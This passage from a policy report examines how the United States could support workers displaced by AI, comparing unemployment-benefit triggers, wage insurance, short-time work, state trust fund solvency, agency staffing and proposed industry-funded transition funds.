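This test is more likely to miss gradual job loss. If AI pushed up national unemployment by 0.03 points a month from 4 percent, the rise over any 12 months would be about 0.36 points. Unemployment would never rise fast enough to meet the 0.5-point test, and it would take more than four years to reach 5.5 percent.

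State triggers work much better when job losses are concentrated in one place. If 40,000 insurance workers lost their jobs in a state with a labor force of two million, unemployment would rise from 4 to 6 percent. The state's unemployed workers would get 13 extra weeks of benefits under the bill, but none under current law.

### From the layoff to the extra payment

Even a trigger that works switches on late. If a clerk is laid off on October 19, 2026, in a wave of layoffs that raises national unemployment by 0.6 points in November and keeps it there, her job loss first shows up in the figures published on December 4. Those figures make up a third of the three-month average, so the average has risen by 0.2 points. It has risen by 0.4 points when December's figures come out in early January, and by 0.6 points in early February. That meets the 0.5-point test, and the trigger switches on about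 109 days after the layoff.

A state-level trigger has a longer delay because the Bureau publishes state figures after the national ones. The bill uses only months for which the Bureau has published data for every state.

In a state with 26 weeks of regular benefits, these delays do not interrupt the clerk's payments. Her benefits last until mid-April, so the state has more than two months to prepare the extra weeks. In Florida, with a waiting week and then 12 weeks of benefits, her last payment covers the week ending January 16. If the extension starts on February 5 and the state needs three weeks to begin paying, she goes six weeks without money. She never receives benefits for about three of those weeks, because the extension had not yet started.

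Detection delay therefore matters mostly where regular benefits are short. Faster statistics would help Floridians somewhat, but a 26-week minimum would eliminate the gap. The minimum would also help in the example of 1.5 million layoffs, where no trigger switches on in time for the people laid off. Equitable Growth points to North Carolina, where workers found less suitable jobs and earned lower wages after the state cut the size and length of benefits in 2013. States would pay for the additional regular weeks themselves, and the effect of longer benefits on job search is a separate question.

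### Triggers aimed at the people affected

If the national unemployment rate misses job losses that fall on a few occupations, a trigger could use unemployment rates by occupation. The household survey asks unemployed people what their last job was, but its sample is too small to measure small occupations reliably. Its 60,000 households contain perhaps 80,000 people in the labor force, so each represents about 2,100 workers. A group of occupations with six million workers would have about 2,800 people in the sample, enough to detect a ten-point rise easily. An occupation with 300,000 workers would have about 140, or about three per state on average, and an unemployment rate of 4 percent could appear as anything from 1 to 7 percent by chance.

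An occupational trigger could therefore work nationally for broad groups, such as office and administrative support, but these groups would combine occupations AI is eliminating with others it has left alone. People in the survey have no reason to lie about their old job, since their answers don't affect their benefits. But once an extension took effect, an agency would have to decide who belonged to the group, and claimants would soon learn which job titles qualified. The agency usually couldn't check a title against wage records, because most states record pay but not occupation.

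UI claims avoid the sampling problem, because a state has a record for every claimant. States already send the Labor Department monthly breakdowns of claimants by industry and occupation. A trigger could switch on when claims from former bookkeepers were, say, twice their level a year earlier. Comparing each state with its own past would reduce the distortion from states where few people claim. The trigger would still miss freelancers, graduates and anyone who didn't apply, and busy clerks may leave the occupation blank or enter it wrongly. If the federal government paid the full cost, states would have an incentive to record doubtful cases as bookkeepers. Basing the trigger on national claims, which no single state could move very far, would weaken that incentive.

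Industry figures are more precise than those from the household survey because the monthly survey of employers is much larger. But they can miss losses concentrated in one occupation. Bookkeepers work in hospitals, builders' offices and banks, so their jobs could disappear without any industry shrinking noticeably. An industry can also lose jobs without anyone becoming unemployed, if employers don't replace people who leave. And the Bureau revises its early figures, so an extension could start because of a loss that later revisions remove.

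Local triggers suit a town that depends on one employer. If an insurer with 1,000 staff closes its office in an area with a labor force of 50,000, and 400 of them are still jobless six months later, local unemployment is 0.8 points higher. The new Medicaid work rules set a precedent for using local unemployment figures by letting states request exemptions for counties with high unemployment. But county estimates are less reliable than state ones, and because they are partly based on UI claims, low take-up can distort them. Officials could also draw the boundaries to favor particular places. Local triggers do nothing for a displaced bookkeeper in Chicago, where thousands of bookkeepers could lose their jobs without changing the city's unemployment rate much. Mass layoff notices could give earlier warning of local losses, but they leave out smaller cuts.

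A trigger based on how long people have been out of work seems the most promising of these. Extended benefits exist for people who can't find a job within six months, and the household survey measures that directly. Suppose 1.8 million people have been unemployed for at least 27 weeks, about a quarter of all unemployed people. Another 600,000 would raise that number by a third but raise the overall unemployment rate by less than 10 percent. The national sample is large enough to detect such a change, and nobody can manipulate the measure by relabeling a job.

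The drawback of a trigger based on long-term unemployment is that people don't count until they have been jobless for six months. The clerk laid off in October would reach 27 weeks in late April, after her regular benefits had ended, and would first appear in figures published in June. The survey also publishes the number of people unemployed for 15 weeks or more. She would enter that group in early February and appear in the figures published in early March, about six weeks before her benefits end. A trigger that used a three-month average might still be late, so it would have to use either a single month's figure, which is noisier, or a low threshold.

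This kind of trigger would also help everyone who ran out of benefits, including people whose old jobs had nothing to do with AI. Workers wouldn't have to prove that AI caused their job loss, but the extension would cost more. Thirteen more weeks for the 600,000 office workers would cost about $3.7 billion at the average benefit. The same 13 weeks for all 2.4 million long-term unemployed people would cost well under $14.8 billion, since many of them never qualified for UI.

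### What automatic triggers would have done in past recessions

In *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022) simulated week-by-week work histories for people in each state and applied different trigger rules to them. They compared the results with the extensions that Congress passed in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009.

Common proposals for automatic triggers would have added about as many weeks of benefits in total as Congress did. But Congress concentrated its weeks in weaker job markets, while triggers designed to switch on at the start of a recession would have paid more when jobs were still relatively easy to find. That is a disadvantage because an extension at the start mostly reaches people who lost their jobs before the recession, and people laid off in the recession still have regular benefits at that point.

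In the simulations, automatic triggers cost almost the same as what Congress did anyway, but they make extensions more predictable. Gruber, in MIT Economics' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*, says that Congress now often extends benefits at the last minute or a week or two after they have expired. In January 2021, this left claimants waiting while states reprogrammed their systems. With a trigger, an agency knows the rules years in advance and can write the software once.

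The American Enterprise Institute (2022), a conservative think tank, reached a very different conclusion about cost. It found that a leading proposal for automatic triggers would have greatly expanded benefits in the past two recessions and added significantly to federal deficits. The two findings are compatible because the think tank counted increases in the amount of benefits as well as their duration, and looked at a different pair of recessions, including the pandemic. A trigger that only adds weeks to existing benefits costs far less than one that also restores a large weekly supplement.

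The estimate of close to zero also assumes that Congress would have acted without a trigger. It did in 2001 and 2008, when unemployment was rising across the country. Congress is much less likely to act when 600,000 office workers run out of benefits while national unemployment is 4.35 percent. If it didn't act, every dollar a trigger paid would be new spending, and it would go to workers who would otherwise get no help.

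Lowering the thresholds to catch such cases would cause more false alarms. The Sahm rule's indicator narrowly crossed its 0.5-point threshold in July 2024, but unemployment was still only 4.4 percent at the end of 2025. If the 2025 bill had been law, every state would have started paying up to 13 extra weeks of benefits in the summer of 2024. People who had been searching for six months would have welcomed the money, and a few months of it would have been a modest expense. A 0.3-point threshold, low enough to catch the example of 1.5 million layoffs, would trigger extra benefits more often when the job market was only cooling. A trigger based on long-term unemployment would cause fewer false alarms, because it counts only people who have already been searching for months.

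## Wage insurance and short-time work

If a bookkeeper loses her job and takes a lower-paid one in a shop, wage insurance would pay her part of the difference between her old wage and her new one for a limited time. Extra weeks of unemployment insurance (UI) would not help her because she is already working again. Short-time work applies earlier, while she still has her old job. Her employer cuts her hours instead of laying her off, and the government replaces part of the pay she loses.

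### How wage insurance works

The United States ran wage insurance inside Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), as a pilot from 2002 and in permanent form from 2009. It was open to workers aged 50 or over whose layoffs the Labor Department had certified as trade-related. Unlike younger workers in TAA, they didn't have to train to get the money. They had to take a job with a different employer at lower pay, and the formula was:

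Yearly payment = ½ × (old yearly pay − new yearly pay)

A worker who went from earning $50,000 to earning $36,000 would have been due half the $14,000 gap, or $7,000 a year, for up to two years. But the program capped the total at $10,000, which she would have reached after about 17 months. It also paid nothing to anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000.

| Old pay | New pay | First-year payment | Second-year payment | Share of two-year loss replaced |
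|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $38,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 | 50% |
| $50,000 | $36,000 | $7,000 | $3,000 | 36% |
| $156,000 | $48,000 | $10,000 | None | 5% |
| $156,000 | $80,000 | None | None | 0% |

These rules come from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), the first study to measure the effects of wage insurance in the US labor market. State agencies calculated the old wage from the hourly rate and hours in the worker's last full week, excluding overtime, bonuses and severance. They took the new wage from pay stubs, checked it every month and paid the worker directly. Agencies therefore didn't have to wait for quarterly wage records, and employers generally didn't know which of their staff received the money.

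The two years began when the worker found a job or ran out of regular UI, whichever came first. Someone who used up 26 weeks of benefits and then searched for six more months had 18 months of payments left. Most recipients never reached the cap. Recipients got about $5,600 on average. Just over 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021.

### Workers on either side of their fiftieth birthday

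Hyman and colleagues used the program's minimum age of 50 to measure its effect. When a plant closes, a 49-year-old and a 51-year-old lose their jobs for the same reason and face much the same job market, but only the older worker can get wage insurance immediately. If employment jumps at 50, the program is a likely cause. The researchers linked TAA petitions to Census Bureau records on 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms and followed the workers for up to four years after the layoff. They left out people who turned 50 soon after losing their jobs, since they could qualify partway through their search.

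Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, and people who receive it tend to stop working. To measure that effect separately, the study used 48,500 workers whose TAA petitions the Labor Department had denied. They faced the same disability rules but had no wage insurance. The table shows how outcomes two years after the layoff changed at age 50.

| Change at age 50 | Petition approved | Petition denied | Difference |
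|---|---|---|---|
| Share in work | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | 16.5 points |
| Earnings as a share of old pay | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | 14.1 points |

Eligibility for wage insurance, whether or not a worker collected it, raised the chance of having a job by an estimated 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. This effect faded to zero after four years, when ineligible workers had caught up. By then eligible workers had earned an estimated $18,260 more in total, not counting the wage insurance itself. That was about 27 percent more than the $68,630 average for workers just too young to qualify.

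Most of that gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. In theory, the subsidy encourages workers to search harder and accept lower-paid jobs. The study found no drop in wages, even though accepting lower offers should reduce them. The likely reason is that employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work longer, so workers who returned sooner avoided part of that penalty.

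About half of the estimated effect in the table comes from the fall in employment at age 50 among workers whose petitions were denied. If disability insurance drew fewer people out of work at the approved firms, the estimate would be too high. The researchers checked this at age 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance doesn't change. Employment among approved workers fell by about as much as it had for denied workers at 50, which is good evidence that the comparison is sound. The main results come from firms where the researchers predicted that many workers would use the program. When they varied that restriction, the four-year gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000.

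*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same economists, reached more cautious conclusions. Using records from Virginia, it found gains in short-run employment but long-run results similar to those of TAA training. It compared workers aged 50 to 54 with workers aged 45 to 49. Since people find it harder to return to work as they get older, that comparison tends to understate the effect of a benefit that only the older group receives.

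### Did it pay for itself?

The average payment in the study was $5,600. A survey found that only 53 percent of eligible workers knew about wage insurance, so the researchers estimated the cost at about $2,970 per eligible worker, plus $149 for administration. They estimated that the government gained $10,818 per eligible worker from income tax on the extra earnings and lower UI payments. That left a net gain of about $7,700 per eligible worker, whereas few programs for displaced workers come close to covering their own costs.

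Wage insurance would save the government less outside TAA. TAA workers in training could draw extended UI for more than two years, so a quick return to work saved many weeks of benefits. In Florida, where UI can stop after 12 weeks, a worker who finds a job in month seven instead of month ten saves the state nothing in benefits. Income tax alone, at the 19.3 percent rate the researchers assume, would bring in about $3,500 on $18,260 of extra earnings. That would barely cover the cost, and only if earnings rose as much as they did under TAA.

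Similar programs abroad had much smaller effects. Canada offered a random sample of displaced workers in five cities 75 percent of the gap between their old and new pay for two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks, but few did. Germany covered half of the gap in the first year and 30 percent in the second for workers aged 50 and over. They had to apply before starting the new job, and participation stayed low. The American pilot also had a 26-week deadline, which the permanent program dropped. More than 30 percent of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so such a deadline would exclude many of the people wage insurance is meant to help.

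### Would it work for younger office workers?

Hyman and colleagues found no clear difference in the effects by education, sex, race or local unemployment. That is encouraging for office workers, and TAA by then also covered some service jobs. But only 17 percent of the approved workers had a college degree, average earnings were about $45,000, and the estimates apply to people who lost their jobs at around 50.

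How much of its cost wage insurance recovers probably depends more on workers' age than on their occupation. In the study, workers just under 50 were out of work for about 18 months on average, which left a lot of time for wage insurance to save. Suppose a 30-year-old claims clerk would normally find a job in four months, and wage insurance shortens her search by about a sixth, the same proportion as in the study. Returning to work three weeks earlier would save about $1,400 in benefits, at the average UI benefit of $475 a week, and bring in perhaps $400 in tax on a $36,000 salary. If wage insurance cost as much per eligible worker as it did in the study, the government would recover a little over half of that cost.

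Wage insurance might also help younger workers change careers. The study found no sign of the benefit supporters had hoped for, that people would move into growing industries and learn on the job while the subsidy made up for low starting pay. About seven in ten re-employed workers had changed industry after four years, with or without wage insurance. But a 30-year-old has more years to benefit from a new career than a 50-year-old, and so may respond more strongly.

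AI could also change the result. In the researchers' model of job search, the subsidy's effect on time out of work is about 40 percent smaller if wage offers don't fall as people stay unemployed. If AI keeps reducing what employers will pay for clerical skills, people who wait longer will be offered lower wages, so a subsidy for returning quickly should have a larger effect. But this assumes there are jobs to return to. Under 0.3 percent of people filing new UI claims were eligible for the TAA program, too few to affect other job seekers' chances. If hundreds of thousands of former clerks all searched harder for the same openings, many would only be taking jobs from one another. Employers who knew that most applicants had a subsidy might also offer lower wages.

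TAA's old limits would exclude many of the people AI may displace. A developer whose pay fell from $156,000 to $80,000 would get nothing, despite losing nearly half her pay. Raising the salary limit to $100,000 without raising the benefit cap would give her $10,000, about 7 percent of what she loses over two years. Covering half her loss would cost $76,000, which is hard to justify for someone earning well above the typical wage.

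### Objections

A worker with a subsidy may take the first job she finds and stay in it, when a longer search would have led to a better one. In the TAA study, though, eligible workers' first jobs paid about the same as other workers' and were at similar employers. The study rules out a fall of 3 percent or more in the pay those employers typically offer. Eligible workers also changed employers no more often. A 28-year-old former accountant who gave up looking for accounting work might lose much more, but the study included nobody like her.

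Wage insurance also pays more to people who used to earn more. If two cashiers each earn $36,000, only the one who used to earn $50,000 in an office gets the extra $7,000. Ordinary UI also pays more to higher earners, and the former office worker may have a mortgage based on her old salary. A tight cap limits the unfairness, while restricting eligibility by the cause of job loss would add to it. The Argument objects to wage subsidies for particular occupations and prefers to rely on UI.

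The most serious limitation of wage insurance is that it pays nothing to people who stay jobless. About a fifth of the workers just under 50 found no job within four years, and eligibility for wage insurance did not measurably change that share. It also pays nothing in the first weeks after a layoff, when a family with no savings needs money most, so it can only supplement unemployment insurance.

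### Plans for AI

Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has promoted wage insurance since a 1986 book with Robert Lawrence. He argued that it should appeal to both parties because it gets people back to work and is "targeted and inexpensive" (Brookings, 2016). In October 2026 he published a detailed proposal, including costs, for protecting workers from disruption by AI (*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*).

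*Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan 2005) proposed paying half of lost wages for two years, up to $10,000 a year, at a cost of about $3.5 billion a year, or roughly $6 billion at today's prices. It would have covered workers hurt by structural change of any kind, so nobody would have had to prove that trade or software was responsible. Because the cap was yearly rather than total, the worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $36,000 would get the full $14,000 over two years.

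The cost of wage insurance depends on how many people take lower-paid jobs. In the earlier example of 1.5 million office layoffs, 900,000 people find new jobs within six months. If 600,000 of them take a pay cut averaging $14,000, wage insurance that covers half the gap would cost $4.2 billion a year. Giving the people still jobless 13 extra weeks of UI would cost $3.7 billion. A government could afford both programs, and they would go to different people.

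Other proposals are less specific. *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), written for the center-left think tank Third Way, proposes temporary federal payments for people over a certain age who take lower-paid work because of AI, but it doesn't set the age, the rate or a cap. Someone would also have to decide whether AI was the cause. Anthropic calls for wage insurance in the milder unemployment scenario of its 2026 policy framework, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, said on Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* that she wants states to try pay top-ups first. State pilots would be a good way to learn how people in their thirties respond.

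Some economists and commentators would go further and create a separate insurance program for AI. In *Resilient by Design* (2025), Marinescu outlines "AI Adjustment Insurance", which would give people displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. It is meant for a temporary rise in unemployment. If large numbers of people stayed jobless, a second program would guarantee them an income and put less emphasis on getting them back to work. A government that planned both programs wouldn't have to know in advance whether high unemployment would last, but it would still need a way to tell when to switch from the first to the second.

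*We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, proposes "AI Displacement Insurance", which would be mandatory for all workers, including freelancers and gig workers. Benefits would depend on past earnings, the chance of finding new work and the amount of retraining needed. Companies that used more AI would pay more into the fund, and recipients who earned more than $400,000 within five years would pay back some of their benefits. Covering freelancers would fill a gap in UI. But an agency would have to predict each worker's job prospects to set their benefit, and nobody can say which occupations AI will affect next.

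*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) proposes that labor unions administer both unemployment benefits and retraining. Union members are already much more likely than other workers to claim unemployment insurance, so this could raise the number of eligible people who apply. The system would take years to build because few private-sector office workers belong to a union.

### How short-time work operates

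Short-time work, unlike wage insurance, can prevent a layoff. In Germany, which has the best-known scheme, an employer with too little work tells the Federal Employment Agency that it is cutting hours. In normal times, at least a third of the staff must be losing more than a tenth of their pay, and the shortage of work must be temporary and unavoidable. The employer pays staff for the hours they work, plus an allowance of 60 percent of their lost take-home pay, or 67 percent for parents. The agency reimburses the employer for the allowance. A worker without children who normally takes home €2,000 a month and moves to half her usual hours would get €1,000 in wages and a €600 allowance.

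This arrangement avoids most of the delays that affect UI. The employer already has everyone's pay and bank details, so the money arrives on the usual payday. One application can cover thousands of people, so workers don't have to file individual claims, and nobody has to determine why a job ended.

About half of US states run a smaller version, called short-time compensation or work sharing, through their UI systems. The employer submits a plan to cut hours instead of laying people off, and if the state approves it, each worker gets a share of her weekly UI benefit that matches her cut in hours. A Californian on $1,000 a week who loses one day in five would earn $800 and receive $90, a fifth of the $450 maximum, for a total of $890. If five such workers each lose a day, the firm cuts as many hours as it would by laying off one of them, and the state pays the same $450 a week, but no one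 loses her job.

The low UI maximum makes the scheme less attractive to better-paid staff. The developer earning $3,000 a week who lost a day would also get only $90, against $600 in lost pay. Many employers have never heard of work sharing, and it accounted for only a small fraction of claims even in 2020. States with outdated computer systems also have to calculate partial benefits for everyone on a plan.

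### Evidence from slumps

The German economy shrank by more than 5 percent in 2009, but unemployment barely rose. Short-time work, which covered about 1.5 million people at its peak, was part of the reason. Many firms also let staff draw down saved overtime, and manufacturers that had recently struggled to find skilled workers were reluctant to lay them off.

Italy provides a better test, because its rules covered some firms and not others of nearly the same size. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais compared the two groups in *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (2023). Firms that could use short-time work cut hours sharply and kept many more people on the payroll, but the effect disappeared when the subsidy ended. Less productive firms were more likely to use the subsidy, and in the long slump that followed the financial crisis it did little for workers' later prospects. It also kept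 workers from moving to more productive firms, though this did fairly little harm while few firms were hiring.

In 2020 governments offered payroll subsidies to far more workers. The United Kingdom's furlough scheme paid 80 percent of wages, up to £2,500 a month, for staff whose employers sent them home. The government announced it on March 20 and opened claims on April 20, and payments followed within days because the tax authority already had payroll reports for every employee. Some people who had just changed jobs missed out at first because they weren't in the reports by the cutoff date. The scheme supported 11.7 million jobs and cost about £70 billion. When it closed in September 2021, more than a million people were still on it, and unemployment kept falling.

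Australia's JobKeeper paid employers a flat A$1,500 a fortnight per worker if their revenue had fallen far enough, usually by 30 percent. As with America's $600 supplement, the flat sum was quick to administer but gave some part-time workers more than their normal pay. Economists at the Reserve Bank of Australia estimated in 2020 that one in five recipients, or at least 700,000 people, would have lost their jobs without the payment, and that the rest would have kept theirs anyway.

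The United States chose forgivable loans to small businesses, which banks issued under the Paycheck Protection Program. David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23 to 34 percent of the $800 billion went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, and that the program cost $170,000 to $257,000 per job preserved for a year. Most of the rest went to owners, shareholders and suppliers. Autor's group blamed much of the waste on the lack of a system for targeting the money. Without payday reports, Washington relied on banks and let almost any small business apply.

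### When the work isn't coming back

Short-time work is most useful when customers will return. A hotel that keeps its trained staff through a three-month closure can reopen immediately, and the staff keep their seniority and pay. If AI now does 40 percent of an insurer's claims work, the same subsidy only postpones layoffs. The insurer could put all 100 of its clerks on a three-day week for a year, but it would still need only 60 of them full time at the end. The other 40 would start looking for jobs a year later, possibly when more clerks from other insurers were looking too. Wage insurance instead encourages workers to move, because it supplements their pay when they take a new job at a lower wage.

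German law tries to limit short-time work to temporary losses of work, but an employer could easily blame a weak market for cuts that software caused. The federal definition of short-time compensation in the United States requires only that shorter hours replace layoffs, so an American firm could more easily use it while adopting AI. Making employers pay part of the cost is a simpler safeguard, because a company that doesn't expect the work to return has little reason to keep paying for short-time work.

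Short-time work could still make sense if the change is small enough for ordinary departures to absorb. Suppose AI does a fifth of the work of 100 Californian clerks, and eight of them leave each year. The company could cut everyone's hours by 20 percent and restore them as people left, reaching 80 full-time clerks in about two and a half years without layoffs. UI would pay each clerk $90 a week in the first year and less later, for a total of about $800,000. Laying off 20 people at the start would cost UI at most $234,000, less than a third as much. The extra spending may be worthwhile in a town with few other employers. If AI did 60 percent of the work, departures would take seven and a half years to reduce the staff enough, and the subsidy would make no sense.

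Short-time work also works well while a company is finding out what its software can do. A firm that cuts hours for six months can restore them if the software makes too many mistakes, whereas rehiring dismissed workers is slow and expensive.

Workers can also use the free time to retrain. Since April 2024 Germany has paid a separate training allowance, at the same 60 or 67 percent of lost take-home pay, to workers whose jobs are at risk from structural change but who could do a different job at the same company. The employer has to pay for the course and generally needs an agreement with the union or works council. For workers the company can't keep, Germany has a version of short-time pay that lasts up to a year. They move to a temporary "transfer company", which pays them from the first payday while they train and look for work elsewhere.

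## Money and staff for a surge in claims

If Congress extended unemployment insurance (UI) or brought back wage insurance, the state agencies that run UI would probably make the payments. In a surge of claims, they need money for benefits, plus staff and software to process the claims. Employers pay for both through separate taxes. A state that runs out of money for benefits can borrow to keep paying them, but it would have a harder time finding more trained staff.

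### What employers pay

Each state taxes the wages that employers pay, up to a yearly cap for each worker. Pennsylvania's cap is $10,000, and established employers there pay between 1.419 and 10.3734 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Pennsylvania Unemployment Tax Rates Unchanged for 2026* (2025). That is $142 to $1,037 a year for each worker who earns at least $10,000. Employers generally pay a higher rate if more of their former workers have drawn benefits.

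The higher rate recovers little from a company that replaces most of its staff. If the medical billing company that cut its workforce from 1,000 to 420 were in Pennsylvania, and its rate went from the lowest to the highest, its tax bill would rise from about $142,000 a year to $436,000. If all 580 former workers drew the national average benefit of about $469 a week for 15 weeks, they would receive $4.1 million. The extra tax would take 14 years to cover that, because the company would pay the higher rate on far fewer people. Other employers would cover the difference until then.

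The cap also means most of the money comes in during the spring. A Pennsylvanian earning $1,000 a week reaches the $10,000 cap by mid-March, and her employer owes no more tax on her wages until the next year. If a wave of layoffs starts in June, the state has to wait until the following April for its next large tax payment.

The Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank, recommends tying the cap on taxable wages to average wages so that tax revenue grows with benefits. Washington State already does this, but its reserves are still low. The Washington Employment Security Department's *Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Forecast* (2026) projected that the state would have enough in reserve to pay 6.7 months of benefits at the end of September, so employers will pay an extra solvency tax in 2027.

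### Trust funds and federal loans

States keep unemployment insurance (UI) taxes in trust fund accounts at the US Treasury. Federal law sets no minimum balance, but the recommended standard is enough to pay one year of benefits at the average cost of the three most expensive years in the past 20, or in a longer period if those 20 years include fewer than three recessions. On January 1, 2026, 18 of the 53 states and territories that run UI met this standard, down from 31 at the start of 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026).

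The table estimates how long four states' funds would last if claims doubled and taxes still raised only enough to pay for 2025's benefits.

| State | Fund on January 1, 2026 | Benefits paid in 2025 (approximate) | Time until the fund is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | $382 million | $3.2 billion | Six weeks |
| New York | $724 million | $3.0 billion | Three months |
| Pennsylvania | $1.73 billion | $1.9 billion | Eleven months |
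| Oregon | $6.95 billion | $0.9 billion | Eight years |

Pennsylvania's unemployment fund equals 0.51 percent of the wages that covered employers paid in 2025, and that year's benefits cost 0.55 percent of those wages. If claims doubled and taxes covered only the usual benefits, the fund would last about 11 months. With no tax coming in, it would last about five and a half months.

An empty state unemployment fund doesn't delay anyone's check, because the state can borrow from the federal government. States have borrowed $111 billion this way since January 2020. They have repaid most of it, some with federal relief money, but California still owed $21.4 billion at the start of 2026, or about $1,460 for each covered worker. It was charged $628 million in interest in the last fiscal year. California EDD's *Federal Unemployment Tax Act* gives a January 2025 forecast of $22.9 billion in debt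 at the end of 2026.

If a state is slow to repay its federal loan, its employers pay more federal unemployment tax. The normal rate is 0.6 percent of a worker's first $7,000, or $42. If a state has a loan outstanding on January 1 of two consecutive years and hasn't repaid it by November 10 of the second year, the rate rises by 0.3 points, and by another 0.3 points each year until the state repays. California employers owed 1.8 percent for 2025, up to $126 per worker, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California, Virgin Islands Get 2025 FUTA Credit Reduction* (2025). A further charge can apply from the fifth year, and the U.S. Department of Labor calculated that it could raise California's rate for 2026 to 5.9 percent, or $413.

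Employers who laid nobody off pay these tax increases too. If claims in Pennsylvania doubled in January 2027 and stayed there, the state would start borrowing around the end of that year, and employers would first pay the higher federal rate in January 2030. The delay helps after a recession, because taxes don't rise while businesses are struggling. But if AI keeps claims high for years, the increases would fall on whichever employers were still hiring.

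States can also cut benefits to rebuild their unemployment funds, and The Century Foundation found that thirteen now offer fewer than 26 weeks of benefits. The federal forecast shows the funds' combined balance, minus loans, reaching $132 billion by 2031, but it assumes that unemployment stays at 3.7 percent.

### Why agencies are short of staff when claims rise

The federal unemployment tax also pays most of the cost of running UI. Congress decides each year how much to give the states, and the Labor Department divides the money largely according to how many claims they handle. Agencies therefore get the least money when unemployment is low, which is when they would have time to train people and replace software.

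The figures in this table come from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook*. First payments count people who started receiving regular benefits, so they leave out the freelancers that states also had to pay in 2020 and 2021.

| Fiscal year | First payments | Administrative spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.1 million | $4.0 billion |
| 2020 | 29.7 million | $5.9 billion |
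| 2021 | 8.9 million | $7.9 billion |
| 2025 | 5.5 million | $4.6 billion |

Administrative spending peaked a year after the number of first payments did. Congress had added $1 billion for administration in March 2020, before it created the pandemic programs, but Evermore calls that too little, too late. Staff hired in April to settle disputed claims can't do the job well until they have learned the state's rules. By 2025, agencies had about a tenth less money than in 2019, after inflation, and slightly more claimants.

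*Unemployment Insurance Administrative Costs Study* (Needels, Hock and colleagues, 2026), conducted for the Labor Department, found that federal grants fell short of states' costs in the years before both the 2008 and 2020 recessions and exceeded them afterwards. From 2002 to 2023 as a whole, the shortfall was at most 3.6 percent, so the timing of the money may be a bigger problem than the total. But many administrators think the total is also too low. Wisconsin's expected federal grant for 2026 is $0.9 million less than it received in 2004, even before adjusting for inflation, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development (2026).

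Congress could pay for a minimum number of trained staff even when there are few claims. Raising administrative spending by 10 percent would cost about $460 million a year, or $3 per covered job. There is some evidence that this would help. Needels and colleagues found that states performed better when they spent a larger share of their budgets on staff time that doesn't depend on the number of claims, but this may be because well-run states choose to spend more that way.

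### What happened to the modernization money

When the pandemic began, more than half of states still ran unemployment insurance on decades-old mainframe computers. Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 to prevent fraud, improve access and speed up payments, then took back half of it in June 2023. With the rest, according to the Century Foundation, the Labor Department sent teams of specialists to 36 states and gave out more than $780 million in grants. States planned about 600 projects and had finished 225 by the end of 2024. Many were modest, such as 61 on identity checks and 31 on clearer letters or better translation.

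On May 22, 2025, the department told states to return whatever they hadn't spent. Asked why, it cited grants for equitable access, which made up $219 million of the total, though many of those projects were already complete. The decision did more damage to larger projects. Eighteen states and the Virgin Islands lost grants worth $204 million, most of them $11.25 million each, for rebuilding their core computer systems by 2028. California's attorney general has sued over the terminated funding (Simmons (2026), in *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Files Lawsuit Against Trump Admin for Terminating Funding*).

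Few results have been measured. In New Jersey, most people can complete the new online application in under 30 minutes, compared with an average of three hours before. This saves claimants time but doesn't speed up the decision on why a job ended. Connecticut has replaced its mainframe, and state officials say applying is now simpler.

Nationally, states made 82 percent of first payments within 21 days at the end of 2024, compared with an average of about 90 percent from 2008 to 2019. States had improved a lot since 2020, but claims had also fallen, so it is hard to say how much the projects contributed. Two people who wrote the foundation's assessment also ran the federal program it covers.

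No state has yet tested its new software in a surge, and new systems can fail too. Florida introduced one in 2013 for about $77 million, but in the first year of the pandemic it still paid most claimants late. Michigan falsely accused thousands of people of fraud through MiDAS, which was also a modern replacement. California planned an eleven-year project after the 2008 recession and was still choosing a contractor when the pandemic arrived. These cases support the department's later approach of having states replace one part at a time and test each part on a small group first.

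### Three proposals to make the AI industry pay

In 2026, three Democratic senators proposed new money for displaced workers, all of it from the technology industry. Mark Warner's bill would stop companies from using bonus depreciation for data centers that use at least a fifth of their capacity for AI. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the first year instead of over several years. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Treasury to pay the extra tax revenue into a new fund each year for five years.

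Making companies deduct the cost of AI servers over several years, instead of all in the first year, would raise money before AI displaced many people, because companies have to build data centers first. But much of the revenue is tax that companies would otherwise have paid later. Suppose profitable companies install $10 billion of AI servers every year. Under the ordinary schedule they deduct only 20 percent of the cost in the first year, so they pay $1.68 billion more tax at the 21 percent corporate rate. In the second year they also deduct part of the cost of the first year's servers, and the gain falls to about $1 billion. It falls to about $120 million in the fifth year and zero in the sixth. The fund would keep growing steadily only if companies installed more every year.

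Warner's fund could save what it doesn't spend, but Congress would have to pass spending laws to release the money, so the fund wouldn't remove the legislative delay. Most of the money would go to training, and it would pay for unemployment benefits and wage insurance only as pilot projects. Workers wouldn't have to show that AI was the main reason they lost their jobs. The bill would also give states grants to add job titles and hours to their wage records, which would make it much easier to extend benefits by occupation.

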